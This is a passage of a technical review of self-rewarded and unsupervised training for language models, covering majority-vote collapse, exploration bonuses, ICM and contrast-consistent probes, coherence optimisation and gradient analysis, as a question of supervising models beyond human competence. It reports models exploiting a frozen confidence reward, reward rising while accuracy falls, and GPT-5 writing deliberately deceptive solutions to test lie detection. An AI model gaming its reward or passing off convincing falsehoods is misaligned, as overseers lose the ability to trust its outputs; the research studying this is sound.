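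The simulations agree with the formula fairly well. For a = 0.5 and λ = 0.1, the measured threshold was 536 problems. Raising λ from 0.035 to 0.28 lowered it from 5,750 to 60, while a sixteenfold change in the number of problems per update only about doubled it. Above the threshold, accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, which is chance, while the reward rose to 0.999. Runs on 584 problems that differed only in their random numbers sometimes collapsed and sometimes didn't, and the outcome was clear within about 100 passes through the problems. Models that started above 79% never changed a majority answer, even with ten times as much training.

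In the simulations, larger groups of samples raise the critical number of problems, to 876 for groups of eight and 1,557 for groups of sixteen. This is compatible with He and colleagues' finding that larger groups collapse sooner, because their 17,000 problems were probably far beyond any of these thresholds, and past the threshold a larger vote only speeds up collapse.

The 500 in the table is not a prediction of He and colleagues' boundary between 128 and 512, because Ding chose λ = 0.1 for the simulations and nobody has measured λ in a pretrained language model.

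Sharing can also help. If an update that makes the model more confident on one problem also makes it more confident in its existing answers to the others, all the problems leave the danger zone sooner. In simulations with enough of this kind of coupling, no run collapsed, even with 32,768 problems. A network that learns general methods might get this protection automatically, or might lose it as training changes what the network shares between problems.

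### Taking the shared bias out of a network

Ding then tested the mechanism in a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models. It had two layers and read six digits, and the correct answer was yes if the first three added up to more than the last three. Ding trained it briefly with labels until it was right on 82% to 92% of new inputs, then switched to majority votes over three samples.

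The ordinary network collapsed more often as the number of problems grew. In one condition, it collapsed in none of six runs on 16 problems and in all six runs on 512 or more problems.

The second version scored each input, scored it again with the two halves swapped, and answered according to the difference. Anything that raises all scores equally cancels out, so the network cannot drift towards answering yes to everything. The constraint suits the task because swapping the halves always reverses the right answer. This version collapsed in 0 of 168 runs, on up to 2,048 problems. Ding then added one parameter that shifted all the answers together. Once that parameter's effect was comparable to the effect of an update on the problem it came from, 335 of 336 runs collapsed.

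Removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it with the rest of the network unchanged brought collapse back, which is strong evidence that the direction caused collapse in this network. The formula was less reliable. Applied to the network before it was trained by vote, it predicted the outcome correctly in 58% of cases, while always predicting collapse would have been right in 73%. One network was confident enough at the start that the theory implied essentially no risk, but it still collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. The predictions fail partly because the sharing between problems changes as the network learns. The fix also relied on an exact symmetry of the task, which a medical diagnosis or a research plan doesn't have.

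*The Race Is Decided Early!* finds that sharing parameters has a similar effect within single questions. A larger step size makes it more likely that a close runner-up wins through luck in the early votes, and shared parameters add a further bias. As the less likely answers lose probability, they pull one of the two leading answers down more than the other, so the answer that starts behind can win most of the time. The experiments covered three language models on multiple-choice questions, with up to 64 questions sharing parameters. In the runs that continued for 300 steps, none of the 1,792 questions where an answer had reached 95% probability switched to a different answer. The training setup therefore influences which answer wins, but neither the step size nor the pattern of sharing depends on which answer is true.

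### The same bonus, before or after a division

A common remedy for sharpening is to reward the model for exploring. Whether this works depends on a detail of the algorithm that few people would think to report.

Most of these experiments use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which subtracts the group's average from each score and then divides by the group's standard deviation. The division makes the penalty for disagreeing with the majority grow as the majority grows, which *JURY-RL* (2026), a paper on training without labels, identifies as a cause of collapse. A dissenting solution scores −1.3 when five of eight solutions are in the majority, −2.6 when seven of eight are, and −5.6 when 31 of 32 are, whether or not it is right.

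*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) analyses a bonus for rare answers. Each solution earns c × −ln(the share of the group that gave its answer), where c sets the bonus's strength. In a group of eight where seven solutions to the counting problem end in 53 and one ends in 47, the vote puts the seven ahead by 1 point. The bonus favours the lone solution by c × ln 7, or 1.95c, so it outweighs the vote if c is more than 0.51.

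If the trainer adds the bonus before the division, the division rescales vote and bonus together and the threshold stays at 0.51. If the trainer adds it afterwards, the division has already stretched the vote's lead from 1 point to 3.02, and c has to exceed 1.55. (A model that still spreads its answers widely needs a little less, about 1.4.)

Hwang and Hwang tested this with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 MATH problems, chosen so that the model's initial majority answer was wrong on half of them. They counted a problem as collapsed when at least 95% of its samples gave the same answer, a narrower definition than the one used here. With no bonus, 66% to 79% of the problems had collapsed after 200 steps. With a bonus of c = 0.6 applied before the division, at most 2% collapsed in any of the six runs. With the same bonus applied after the division, 62% to 77% collapsed, about the same as with no bonus.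 Tests of other values put the threshold between 0.45 and 0.6 for a bonus applied before the division, and between 1.2 and 1.8 for one applied after it.

This result weakens any broad claim that tuning can't help. A researcher who added the bonus after the division, at a strength that works before it, would have concluded that exploration bonuses fail. Penalties for drifting from the original model are usually added after the division too, so their effective strength changes as the model concentrates. Like He and colleagues, Hwang and Hwang find that raising the sampling temperature only changes the speed of the process.

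### Published stabilisers

Several groups have changed the update rule in other ways. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces collapse to the few tokens that spell out the final answer. In its experiments, the number of different final answers in each batch of problems fell along with accuracy, until the model gave the same answer across whole batches. A shared bias would produce this pattern in a real language model. The paper's method computes the reward from the answers but blocks the update from changing the answer tokens directly, so that only the reasoning before them is trained directly. It also replaces the all-or-nothing vote with a score equal to each answer's share of the samples, and improves the estimate of that share by having the model compare pairs of its own solutions.

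They trained three models on 7,500 MATH problems and averaged accuracy over nine tests:

| Model | Untrained | Majority vote | Ye and colleagues' method | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 24.0% | 32.6% | 35.2% | 35.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 28.0% | 30.9% | 31.2% | 31.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.5% | 41.4% | 43.3% | 43.9% |

The method came within a point of label-based training on all three models, which is a good result, and the comparison gave majority vote an advantage. When a rival method collapsed, Ye and colleagues reported its score at its best point in training, which they found using a validation set with answers. But the method doesn't remove every shared bias, since a model could still learn to write reasoning that leads to the same answer each time.

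*RESTRAIN* (Yu, 2025) starts from the observation that accuracy drops sharply when the majority is small. If the most common answer gets fewer than a set number of votes, the method treats all the solutions as wrong, cancels their rewards and penalises the whole group. It also gives more weight to problems on which the original model's answers were more consistent. It computes those weights once, from a frozen copy of that model, so that training can't inflate them.

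Freezing the confidence score used as a reward doesn't always help. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, describes a comparison in which the model learned to exploit a frozen score near step 100, while a score that changed with the model held up for 150 steps. Other studies in the survey ran the changing score for longer, and it collapsed too.

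### Stable and still wrong

Suppose that one of these methods works and the model never collapses. Its answers need not be any better.

The gap is clearest in Ding's own remedy, which adds a bonus for keeping the answers balanced across each batch, so that drifting towards yes on everything lowers the model's reward. In the simple simulations, no run collapsed when the bonus was large enough, and accuracy stayed at 78%. In the small Transformer, seven of eight runs collapsed without the bonus, and none of 24 did with a weight of 0.5 or more. But even with the bonus, accuracy on new inputs fell from 82% before the vote training to about chance.

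A network has many shared directions, so once the bonus blocked the strongest, the next one took over. The network settled on a confident, balanced rule unrelated to the sums. Ding found no simple feature of the input that matched the rule more than 58% of the time. These runs don't meet Ding's definition of collapse, which requires more than three quarters of the problems to get the same answer. But their reward rose while their accuracy fell, which is collapse in the sense used here. A supervisor would also find these runs harder to recognise than a model that says yes to everything.

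Hwang and Hwang prove a more general limit for a single question in isolation: an exploration bonus that treats all answers alike never changes their order. The most common answer stays the most common, and the bonus affects only the size of its lead. Correcting a wrong consensus requires something that treats right and wrong answers differently, such as a verifier. Shared parameters can get around this limit because training on other questions can reorder the answers to this one, as in the run on 32 mostly wrong votes. That helps only if the mistakes on different questions don't all push the parameters in the same direction, which is the subject of *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*.

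Gupta and Joshi also conclude from their survey that stabilisers with no external signal delay collapse but cannot correct a systematically wrong consensus. They base the claim about delay on five papers, but the claim about correction on only one, *SPINE* (2025), whose method keeps the model's uncertainty within a fixed band during training and updates only the tokens at which its reasoning could branch. *SPINE* acknowledges that when the consensus is consistently wrong, the method can stabilise training but gives no corrective signal, and may reinforce the wrong solutions. This acknowledgement covers one method and is not a test of all stabilisers, though Hwang and Hwang's proof makes it hard to see how a different bonus would avoid this limitation.

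In Hwang and Hwang's experiment on 128 problems, preventing collapse also removed most of the gain in single-sample accuracy. With the bonus in the right place, a single sample was correct 36.5% of the time, hardly better than the 35.4% before training, while ordinary majority-vote training reached 48.1%. But with the bonus, at least one of 32 samples was correct on 71% of problems, against 56% without it. When a separate scoring model chose the best of 32 samples, it picked a correct one on 56.9% of problems with the bonus, 52.6% without it, and 60.3% with the untrained model's samples.

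## The case that supervision only has to draw out what the model knows

Some researchers accept that, by the data processing inequality, a model can't learn anything new about the world from its own outputs, but deny that this is a problem for supervision. If a model already does better than people at some task, its parameters already contain knowledge that people lack. The supervisor only has to elicit that knowledge, and a signal that adds no information may be good enough for that. On this view, the inequality doesn't limit how much of the model's knowledge people can elicit.

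The view also comes from distrust of human labels. A model trained to imitate people picks up their mistakes, and one rewarded for convincing people may learn to write convincing falsehoods. Both problems get worse as questions get harder.

### Looking for truth in the activations

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) looked at models' activations, the numbers a network computes between its input and output, rather than at what the models wrote. They reasoned that because truth is useful for many tasks, a model may represent it internally even when its training leads it to write something false.

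Their method, contrast-consistent search, starts with yes-or-no questions such as whether 22 + 59 = 237. A program writes out each question twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No", and records the model's activations for both. It subtracts the average "Yes" activations from those of each "Yes" version and does the same for "No", because otherwise the main difference between the versions would be the word itself. It then fits a probe, a small function that turns activations into a probability that the statement is true, without changing the language model.

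The program fits the probe without labels. If the probe gives the "Yes" version probability p and the "No" version probability q, the program minimises

loss = (p − (1 − q))² + (the smaller of p and q)²

The first term rewards consistency, since the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1. The second rewards confidence. Without the second term, a probe could answer 50% to everything and have no loss, and without the first, it could have no loss by calling both the statement and its negation false. With both terms, these probes have losses of 0.25 and 1, while a probe that answers 0.9 for a statement and 0.2 for its negation has a loss of 0.05.

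Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten sets of questions, but left one model out of the averages because it had trained on most of the test material. The unsupervised probe was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the model directly and taking its more probable answer gave 62.8%, or 67.2% after the researchers shifted the threshold so that the two possible answers came out equally often. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%, so the unsupervised probe closed only about a quarter of the gap between 67.2% and the accuracy possible with labels.

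They also found that truth was fairly easy to locate. Taking the direction in which the paired activations differed most, with no consistency rule, gave 70.1% accuracy. They concluded that truth is often a salient feature, meaning that it stands out in the network without supervision, and later work on elicitation relies heavily on this idea. They said their method requires a model that can judge whether a statement is true and does so as it reads. They wrote that it is unclear when these conditions hold, and it would be hard to find out on questions beyond human competence.

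### Labels that predict one another

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) presents the most ambitious version of this idea, an algorithm called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). ICM turns a task into claims that are true or false, such as "this solution is correct", and searches for the set of true/false labels that is most coherent as a whole, according to the model. The researchers then fine-tune the model on those labels.

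The search scores a set of labels in two ways. The first is mutual predictability, P. For each claim, the program shows the model all the other claims with their labels and records the probability that the model gives to this claim's label. P is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities, so it is highest when the model could guess every label from the rest. The second is I, a count of logical contradictions, such as calling two different answers to the same maths problem both correct. The overall score is

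U = αP − I

where α sets how much predictability matters relative to contradictions. Wen and colleagues start with α = 50.

They illustrate the score with four claims that form two contradictory pairs: lying is more harmless than honesty, and the reverse; cheating on a program's tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse. The table shows three ways to label the claims, with invented probabilities.

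| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the others | P | I | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| false, true, false, true | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −21 |
| true, false, false, true | 0.40 | −3.67 | 0 | −183 |
| true, true, true, true | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −14 |

The second labelling scores badly because no single idea of harmlessness fits it. The third ignores the claims, but it is very predictable, because a language model that has just read three claims marked "true" predicts "true" for the next. This is the same kind of failure as a model that answers "1" to every problem.

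The consistency term exists to exclude such labellings. In this example it fails to, because at α = 50 a contradictory pair costs only 2 points (the formula counts each pair twice), which a tiny gain in predictability outweighs. Wen and colleagues saw something similar in practice. Maximising U still left many contradictions, so they made the search repair them directly:

1. Label eight randomly chosen claims at random and repair any contradictions.
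2. Pick another claim, strongly favouring claims that have a logical connection to those already labelled.
3. Show the model the other labelled claims and give this one the label that the model finds more probable.
4. If the new label contradicts an old one, try every consistent combination for the pair and use the one with the highest U.
5. Keep the change if it raises U. If it lowers U by some amount d, keep it anyway with probability e^(−d/T), where T starts at 10 and slowly falls.

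The search has a 61% chance of accepting a change that lowers U by 5 at the first step and about a 2% chance at the thousandth, so it can recover from a bad start and becomes more stable later. It can also revisit claims it has already labelled. When Wen and colleagues made all eight starting labels wrong on one task, accuracy fell only moderately.

How much the consistency rule matters depends on the task. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, removing the rule made the results only moderately worse. On Alpaca, where the task is to say which of two replies is more helpful and harmless, the search without the rule almost always ended by giving every claim the same label. The rule also adds a small piece of outside evidence, since a person has to know which answers exclude each other.

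### Parity with labels

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama models on about 2,000 to 2,500 claims for each of the three main tasks. They compared ICM's labels with reference labels, which were the true labels except on Alpaca, where ordinary annotators supplied them. They also tried the probe from Burns and colleagues and labels written by OpenAI's GPT-4o.

| Task | Reference labels | ICM labels | GPT-4o labels | Probe |
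|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (is this solution to a school maths problem correct?) | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% | 63.0% |
| Alpaca | 65.5% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 53.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5% | 79.7% | 77.0% | – |

The blog task matters most for supervision because people are bad at it. Five hired annotators, all native speakers, were right on only 60% of the test pairs, and their labels for the 48 training pairs were barely better than chance. Without any help from them, ICM reached about 80%, matching the accuracy that the true labels gave.

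Another comparison supports the idea that ICM's labels draw on something already in the model. Wen and colleagues randomly flipped some of the true labels until they were only as accurate as ICM's. Models that used these labels always did worse than models that used ICM's. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's understanding of the task better. If so, ICM's mistakes probably fit that understanding too, which would make them harder to average away than random ones.

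They then used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of replies and trained a reward model (a model that scores replies) on the labels. With this reward model, they trained a chat assistant based on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet over 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning. A second assistant learned from a reward model trained on Anthropic's production-quality human labels. A third reward model, based on the larger Claude 4 Opus, scored both assistants. They scored about the same on average, but the unsupervised assistant was better at chat and safety and worse at maths and code.

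This is more modest than the original claim. The first version of the paper, from June 2025, used the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, and its unsupervised assistant won 60% of head-to-head comparisons. The revised paper also compares the accuracy of the reward models: with 5,000 examples each, ICM slightly beat human labels on Haiku but trailed them on Sonnet. Good human labels helped the stronger model more, the opposite of what supporters of this view would hope for. Wen and colleagues still expect ICM to win once models are broadly superhuman, and it did beat human labels on Sonnet when people had labelled only 512 pairs.

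### Poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues also designed a task that their method, ICM, could not solve. They imagined a supervisor who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, generated pairs of poems in which only one mentioned it, and asked Llama to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing.

The model can easily tell whether a poem contains the word "sun", but it had no way to know that this supervisor cared about that. One sentence of instruction would have told it so. "Salient" here means that the model has the concept and also connects it with the words of the task.

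So the supervisor still has to say what they want when using elicitation. Wen and colleagues suggest that people write down principles, use ICM to judge which replies follow them, and check that the model interprets the principles as intended.

Failure on the sun task is harmless, since chance accuracy is easy to spot with a few labels. It would be worse if the model labelled by a concept close to the right one, such as what experts believe instead of what is true. The labels would then be consistent, mutually predictable and mostly right on questions that people can check. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) found in stress tests that methods of this kind tend to follow the most salient feature.

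### Why coherent answers might be true

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, try to explain why these methods work. They consider a whole list of answers, one for each question in a set. The list's coherence is the sum of log-probabilities as the model answers the questions in turn, with its earlier answers in view:

coherence = log₂ P(answer 1) + log₂ P(answer 2, given answer 1) + log₂ P(answer 3, given answers 1 and 2) + …

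Ignoring the minus sign, this is the number of bits needed to encode the list with the best code based on the model, so the most coherent list is the one that compresses best. ICM's mutual predictability is similar, but the model predicts each answer from all the others, not just the earlier ones.

Coherence can overturn a majority vote. The earlier counting question was how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5, and the right answer is 47. A second question is how many are divisible by neither, and the right answer is 53. Here are two imaginary models.

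| 3 or 5 | Neither | First model | Coherence | Second model | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 (right) | 53 (right) | 40% | −1.32 | 40% | −1.32 |
| 53 (wrong) | 47 (wrong) | 30% | −1.74 | 45% | −1.15 |
| 53 (wrong) | 53 (right) | 30% | −1.74 | 15% | −2.74 |

A separate vote on each question gives 53 and 53 for the first model, with 60% and 70% of the votes. These can't both be right, because the two answers should add up to 100. The most coherent pair is 47 and 53, so judging the answers together recovers the correct minority answer to the first question, which majority voting on single questions can't do.

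The second model makes its mistake more systematically. When it forgets the overlap, it usually subtracts the wrong total from 100, so its two wrong answers are consistent with each other. The vote still gives the right answer to the second question, but both answers in the most coherent pair are wrong.

Theorem 5.5, the main result of Qiu and colleagues, covers the case where N questions have labels. Many different lists of answers will match all the labels but disagree on the other questions. A standard remedy is to choose the list with the highest accuracy on the labelled questions minus a penalty for lists that take many bits to write down. The length in bits depends on the prior, which is the probability model used to encode the list. The theorem gives a lower bound on the chosen list's accuracy that holds except with some small probability δ. The bound is highest when the prior is as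 close as possible to the process that generated the true answers. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained language model is the closest available prior.

They acknowledge that raising a floor is weaker than showing that a method does best in practice, and that they have not compared coherence with other penalties. The floor is very low. It equals the average accuracy of answers from a reference distribution, minus √(2 log₂(1/δ) ÷ N), minus a smaller term that depends on the prior. The proof needs log₂(1/δ) to be much larger than the length of a typical list. If the list takes 1,000 bits and "much larger" means ten times, the floor stays below zero until there are more than 20,000 labels.

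ICM uses no labels, so to cover methods like it, Qiu and colleagues treat the model's pretraining text as the labelled data. They conjecture that maximising coherence alone then does roughly the same thing as the penalised method, but they give a heuristic argument, not a proof. The theorem also assumes that the labelled questions are a random sample of all questions. This assumption fits supervision beyond human competence poorly, because pretraining text is mostly human writing and is unlikely to contain right answers to questions that nobody can answer. Qiu and colleagues write that the harm to accuracy can be arbitrarily large when the new questions have nothing in common with the labelled ones.

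They also state when the approach should fail. The list of true answers must be more coherent than an average list drawn from the prior, or the method may settle on answers that are coherent but false. Meeting this condition isn't enough. In the second model above, the condition holds, since the true pair has a coherence of −1.32 and the average is −1.46, but the most coherent pair is wrong. The true list must be more coherent than every false one, and whether it is depends on how systematic the model's errors are.

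Their experiments are small, but some are encouraging. In one, GPT-5 wrote both honest and deliberately deceptive solutions to hard maths problems, and a model with only 0.6 billion parameters judged them. The judge assigned higher probability to the deceptive solutions when it scored them one at a time. But when the researchers measured how much solutions to related problems raised each other's probability, the honest ones scored higher. A weak supervisor might therefore catch lies that it can't detect individually. GPT-5 wrote these lies on request, however, and Qiu and colleagues don't know whether the method would catch deception that arises in training.

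Another experiment shows that answers can become more coherent in an unwanted way. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered twelve science questions and four emotional ones, then repeatedly rewrote each answer with the others in view. After 2,048 rounds, the science answers had taken on the emotional style. Its account of photosynthesis included the phrase "A sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". Qiu and colleagues call this setup lightly cherry-picked, and it measured style, not accuracy. But the answers became more alike across questions, which is the method's aim.

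### Who checked the answers

All of these successes depended on someone else's knowledge of the answers, at least for measurement. Burns and colleagues used labels even to interpret their probe. The loss doesn't distinguish a probe for truth from a probe for falsehood, so they scored both readings and reported the better one, though they also describe a way to choose between them without labels in principle. Researchers could score the blog task because the bloggers had stated their own gender. The chat assistant had no such answer key, and its parity with the human-supervised version was measured only with another reward model.

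Wen and colleagues used labels to measure their method, which is fair, and were careful to keep them out of the search. They adjusted α based on how fast the search ran, and they repeated the experiment on a copy of the data with the labels deleted. But each result shows only that the model's most coherent answers were right on tasks where people had the answers. To trust the method elsewhere, a supervisor has to assume the same holds on questions nobody can check.

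Some of the parity also has simpler causes. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, January 2026) tested which parts of ICM account for its performance. Showing the model a few examples with random labels closed between 53% and 93% of the gap between asking with no examples and showing it many examples with true labels. Even a wrong label shows the model what kind of answer the task requires. A method that takes little compute, which fed the model's predictions back to it as examples and made them logically consistent, closed 83% to 100% of the gap without computing mutual predictability. Matching the performance of a couple of thousand true labels is apparently not very difficult on these tasks.

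The baseline was also too low. The original prompts ended in a stray space, which may have hurt Llama's accuracy because the model tends to expect a number after one. Without examples, Shrivastava and colleagues got about 75% on the blog task, where Wen and colleagues had reported about 65%. The model still beats people by a wide margin, but ICM accounts for less of that margin.

The TruthfulQA result has a bigger problem because, according to Shrivastava and colleagues, the consistency rule for this task came from the true labels. One question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host its country's government, and the possible answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. All four are marked false, so the rule requires the search to give them the same label. A model that is sure London is wrong will then label the other three correctly, even if it knows nothing about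 them. The GSM8K result doesn't have this leak, because its rule needs only the answers themselves.

### Searching for labels and training on them

In the original ICM algorithm, the model that scores the labels stays frozen during the search, and fine-tuning happens afterwards on the finished set. In the self-rewarded training that collapses, the reward shifts as the model changes. Because of this difference, ICM's success is little evidence that prolonged training on an intrinsic signal can work, and collapse in that training is only weak evidence against ICM.

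Shrivastava and colleagues come close to a direct test, using their simpler methods. They had the model label 512 examples, trained it on them, had the updated model label the next 512, and so on. With about 2,000 examples, this worked nearly as well as training on true labels. With about 30,000, most methods didn't improve, and some fell to 50–55% accuracy, close to guessing, within one or two passes through the data. Fine-tuning on one fixed set of labels avoided the collapse, but the extra data still didn't help, whereas it improved training on true labels by about 10 points.

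Keeping the labels fixed prevented the collapse, as defenders of elicitation would expect. But if training only had to draw out existing knowledge, a larger set of true labels shouldn't have helped so much. Shrivastava and colleagues think the larger runs taught the model something new, though they did not test ICM at this size.

The version of ICM used for the Claude 4 Sonnet assistant is also closer to self-training than the original. Showing the model thousands of long conversations at once is impractical, so Wen and colleagues split the data into parts, fine-tune a model on all but one part and use it to relabel the part left out. They describe then training on the merged labels and carrying the resulting model into the next round. Qiu and colleagues recommend starting again from the original model each round, because continuing from the last round's model usually gives poor results.

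Accuracy can fall even in the frozen search. Shrivastava and colleagues ran the published ICM code on Alpaca with the published settings. Label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46%, below chance, before the search had labelled all 256 examples. On the blog task it reached about 65% and drifted down to 60%. Other researchers told them of similar trouble. Stopping at the peak would have avoided the fall on Alpaca, but finding the peak takes correct labels, and a supervisor without them would have only U to go by.

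## Whether a model's errors cancel or add up

The theorem about majority voting treats each question separately and predicts that a wrong consensus will only grow stronger. But a trainer uses rewards from dozens or hundreds of problems to make one change to the parameters used for all of them. Wrong votes that push the model in unrelated directions may largely cancel out, while whatever the right votes have in common builds up. Wrong votes that push in the same direction build up too. Averaging does not remove shared errors, which are mistakes that recur in the same form across questions or models. Much of the dispute between people who think votes cannot add knowledge and people who blame the training setup depends on how common shared errors are.

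### One update from many problems

In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang work out how errors combine when the reward comes from majority voting. Each solution has a gradient, the direction in which to move the parameters to make that solution more probable. A training step adds up the gradients of all the solutions in a batch, weighting each by how far its reward is above or below its group's average. The vote and the true label give different rewards only on problems where the majority answer is wrong, so the entire difference between training on votes and training on true labels in that step comes from those problems.

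A single training problem has little influence on the model's answer to that problem. In Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small step along a problem's own gradient changed the model's output on that problem only 1.7 to 1.9 times as much as a step along another problem's gradient. In batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in its output. In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 of the problems studied, but the rest of the batch usually outweighed the wrong label. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the vote-based update still made a correct solution more likely on 82% of those 76 problems.

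They split the vote-based update into two parts:

vote update = (1 − β) × label update + E

Here E is the part at right angles to the label update. The number β measures shrinkage, the fraction of the label update that the vote fails to deliver. The length of E divided by the length of the label update is the misdirection, R. Shrinkage acts much like a smaller step size, but misdirection sends the model somewhere else. The cosine of the angle between the two updates is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated:

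cosine = (1 − β) ÷ √((1 − β)² + R²)

At the start of training, β was −0.055 and R was 0.428, which gives a cosine of 0.93, or an angle of about 22 degrees. By step 20, R had fallen to 0.24 and the angle to 14 degrees.

### Why unrelated errors fall behind

Suppose a trainer adds up B gradients of length s, and the average cosine between pairs of them is ρ. The length of the sum follows from

length² = B × s² × (1 + (B − 1) × ρ)

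If ρ is zero, the length grows with the square root of B, like a random walker's distance from the starting point. If ρ is even slightly positive, the length eventually grows in proportion to B, with the change at around B = 1/ρ. With ρ = 0, 100 gradients of length 1 add up to a length of 10, and 10,000 add up to 100. With ρ = 0.02, the totals are 17 and about 1,420.

The table applies this to a batch in which the vote is wrong on 30% of problems. It assumes that the label gradients have an average cosine of 0.02, close to the measured value, and that the errors are as long as the label gradients.

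| Problems in the batch | Misdirection if errors are unrelated | Misdirection if errors also have a cosine of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.30 |

Unrelated errors average out as the batch grows, however often the vote is wrong, but aligned errors leave some error that no batch size can remove.

Random mistakes are the extreme case of unrelated errors. If each reward is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, the expected update is 1 − 2ε times the correct one. Flipping 30% of rewards therefore shrinks the expected update to 40% of its correct length without changing its direction. At 50% the expected update is zero, and above 50% it points in the opposite direction.

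### Votes compared with labels

In real models, even two label-based updates from different problems don't agree perfectly, because most of each gradient is specific to its own problem. Wilson and colleagues therefore split the problems into two halves and compared the vote update from one half with the label update from the other. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the cosine was 0.834, compared with 0.842 between the label updates from the two halves and 0.831 between the vote updates. Dividing 0.834 by the square root of 0.842 × 0.831 removes the noise from using a limited number of problems and gives an agreement of 1.00.

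The result was the same for all five models tested, which came from two families and had 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The estimates ran from 0.997 to 1.013, and every margin of error included 1. Estimates above 1 come from sampling error. For one of the Llama models the margin was about ±0.08, so the test could have missed a modest difference from 1. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the errors from wrong votes were no more aligned with one another than the gradients from a purely random reward.

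They then corrupted the true labels in two ways, using the same solutions each time. One version flipped rewards at random. The other flipped the rewards of the longest correct solutions and the shortest incorrect ones, so that every error favored short solutions.

| Reward (Qwen3-1.7B-Base) | Solutions with the wrong reward | Agreement with the label update |
|---|---|---|
| Labels flipped at random | 20% | 1.01 |
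| Labels flipped at random | 31% | 1.04 |
| Labels flipped by the length rule | 10% | 0.77 |
| Labels flipped by the length rule | 20% | 0.29 |
| Labels flipped by the length rule | 31% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Self-certainty | – | 0.90 |

With 20% of the rewards wrong, random errors left the direction intact, but errors from the length rule nearly destroyed it. This also helps explain why each confidence reward fails in its own way. A reward that favors one type of solution, such as a short or confident one, makes the same error on every problem. Self-certainty's agreement fell further on the two Llama models, to between 0.76 and 0.79 even after an adjustment for length.

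The main results leave out problems on which every solution earns the same true reward, because these produce no label update to compare with. This removed 92 of 256 problems for Qwen3-4B-Base. The model never solved some of them in 16 attempts, and on those the vote still rewards the most common wrong answer. With all 92 put back, the estimated agreement was still 0.985, but the misdirection in the batch rose from 0.43 to 0.75. The omission matters most for supervision on questions well beyond a model's ability, where problems like these would make up most of the batch.

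Random errors also do harm over a full training run, even if they don't change the direction of each expected update. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating System Bias in Self-Rewarding RL*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on synthetic arithmetic with a controlled share of wrong rewards. With more errors, the model learned more slowly and reached lower final accuracy, and beyond some level the training collapsed. At the same error rate, rewarding wrong solutions did more damage than failing to reward right ones. When the model set its own rewards, errors quickly became more frequent during training and shifted towards rewarding wrong solutions.

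### Twenty steps of training

Wilson and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same sequence of maths problems, once with true labels and once with votes. Each step used 256 problems with 16 solutions per problem. They tested both models on MATH-500, which includes 134 problems at the highest difficulty level. The original model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of those 134. After 20 steps of training by vote, the majority answer was right on 13 of the 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would change. Only 3 of the other 68 went from right to wrong.

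Even so, training on true labels did better than training on votes. Averaged over all 500 problems, single-sample accuracy rose by about 24 points with votes and 26 with labels. The accuracy of a majority vote over 64 samples rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes and to 84.5% with labels. Training on votes therefore gave about 90% of the gain in single-sample accuracy that labels gave, but only about a quarter of the gain in majority-vote accuracy. This is close to what He and colleagues' sharpening account would predict.

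It's not clear why the runs separate when each update points in the right direction. Doubling the batch did not close the gap. Part of the reason may be that the errors were slightly correlated from one step to the next, with an average cosine of 0.03, against 0.001 for a random reward and 0.40 for the label updates. Over nine steps, the total error grew as the number of steps to the power 0.59, compared with 0.54 for the same errors with random signs. The excess is small but unlikely to be chance (p = 0.005). But the label signal grew faster, with an exponent of 0.76, so these figures don't predict collapse.

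The biggest limitation is that the run was short. It ended at step 26, having used less than a quarter of its 29,000 problems, whereas He and colleagues saw collapse after anything from tens of steps to 1,000, depending on the settings. After step 15, the vote-trained model's next-token probabilities began to spread out sharply, but the researchers did not analyze that stage.

They expect errors to accumulate when a model sees the same problems repeatedly, and recommend fresh and varied ones. But in the experiment on dataset size, training stayed stable on small sets repeated many times and collapsed on large ones. Ding's account of a shared direction, in which a tiny common bias reinforces itself, fits that result better.

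Another finding complicates the advice to hold the judge fixed. At step 20, votes from the frozen original model were almost as accurate as votes from the current one (33% of problems right, against 35%), but they delivered only 63% of the label update, while the current model's votes delivered 98%. Freezing the source of the labels may prevent drift, but here it lost a good part of the useful signal.

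### Learning from wrong answers

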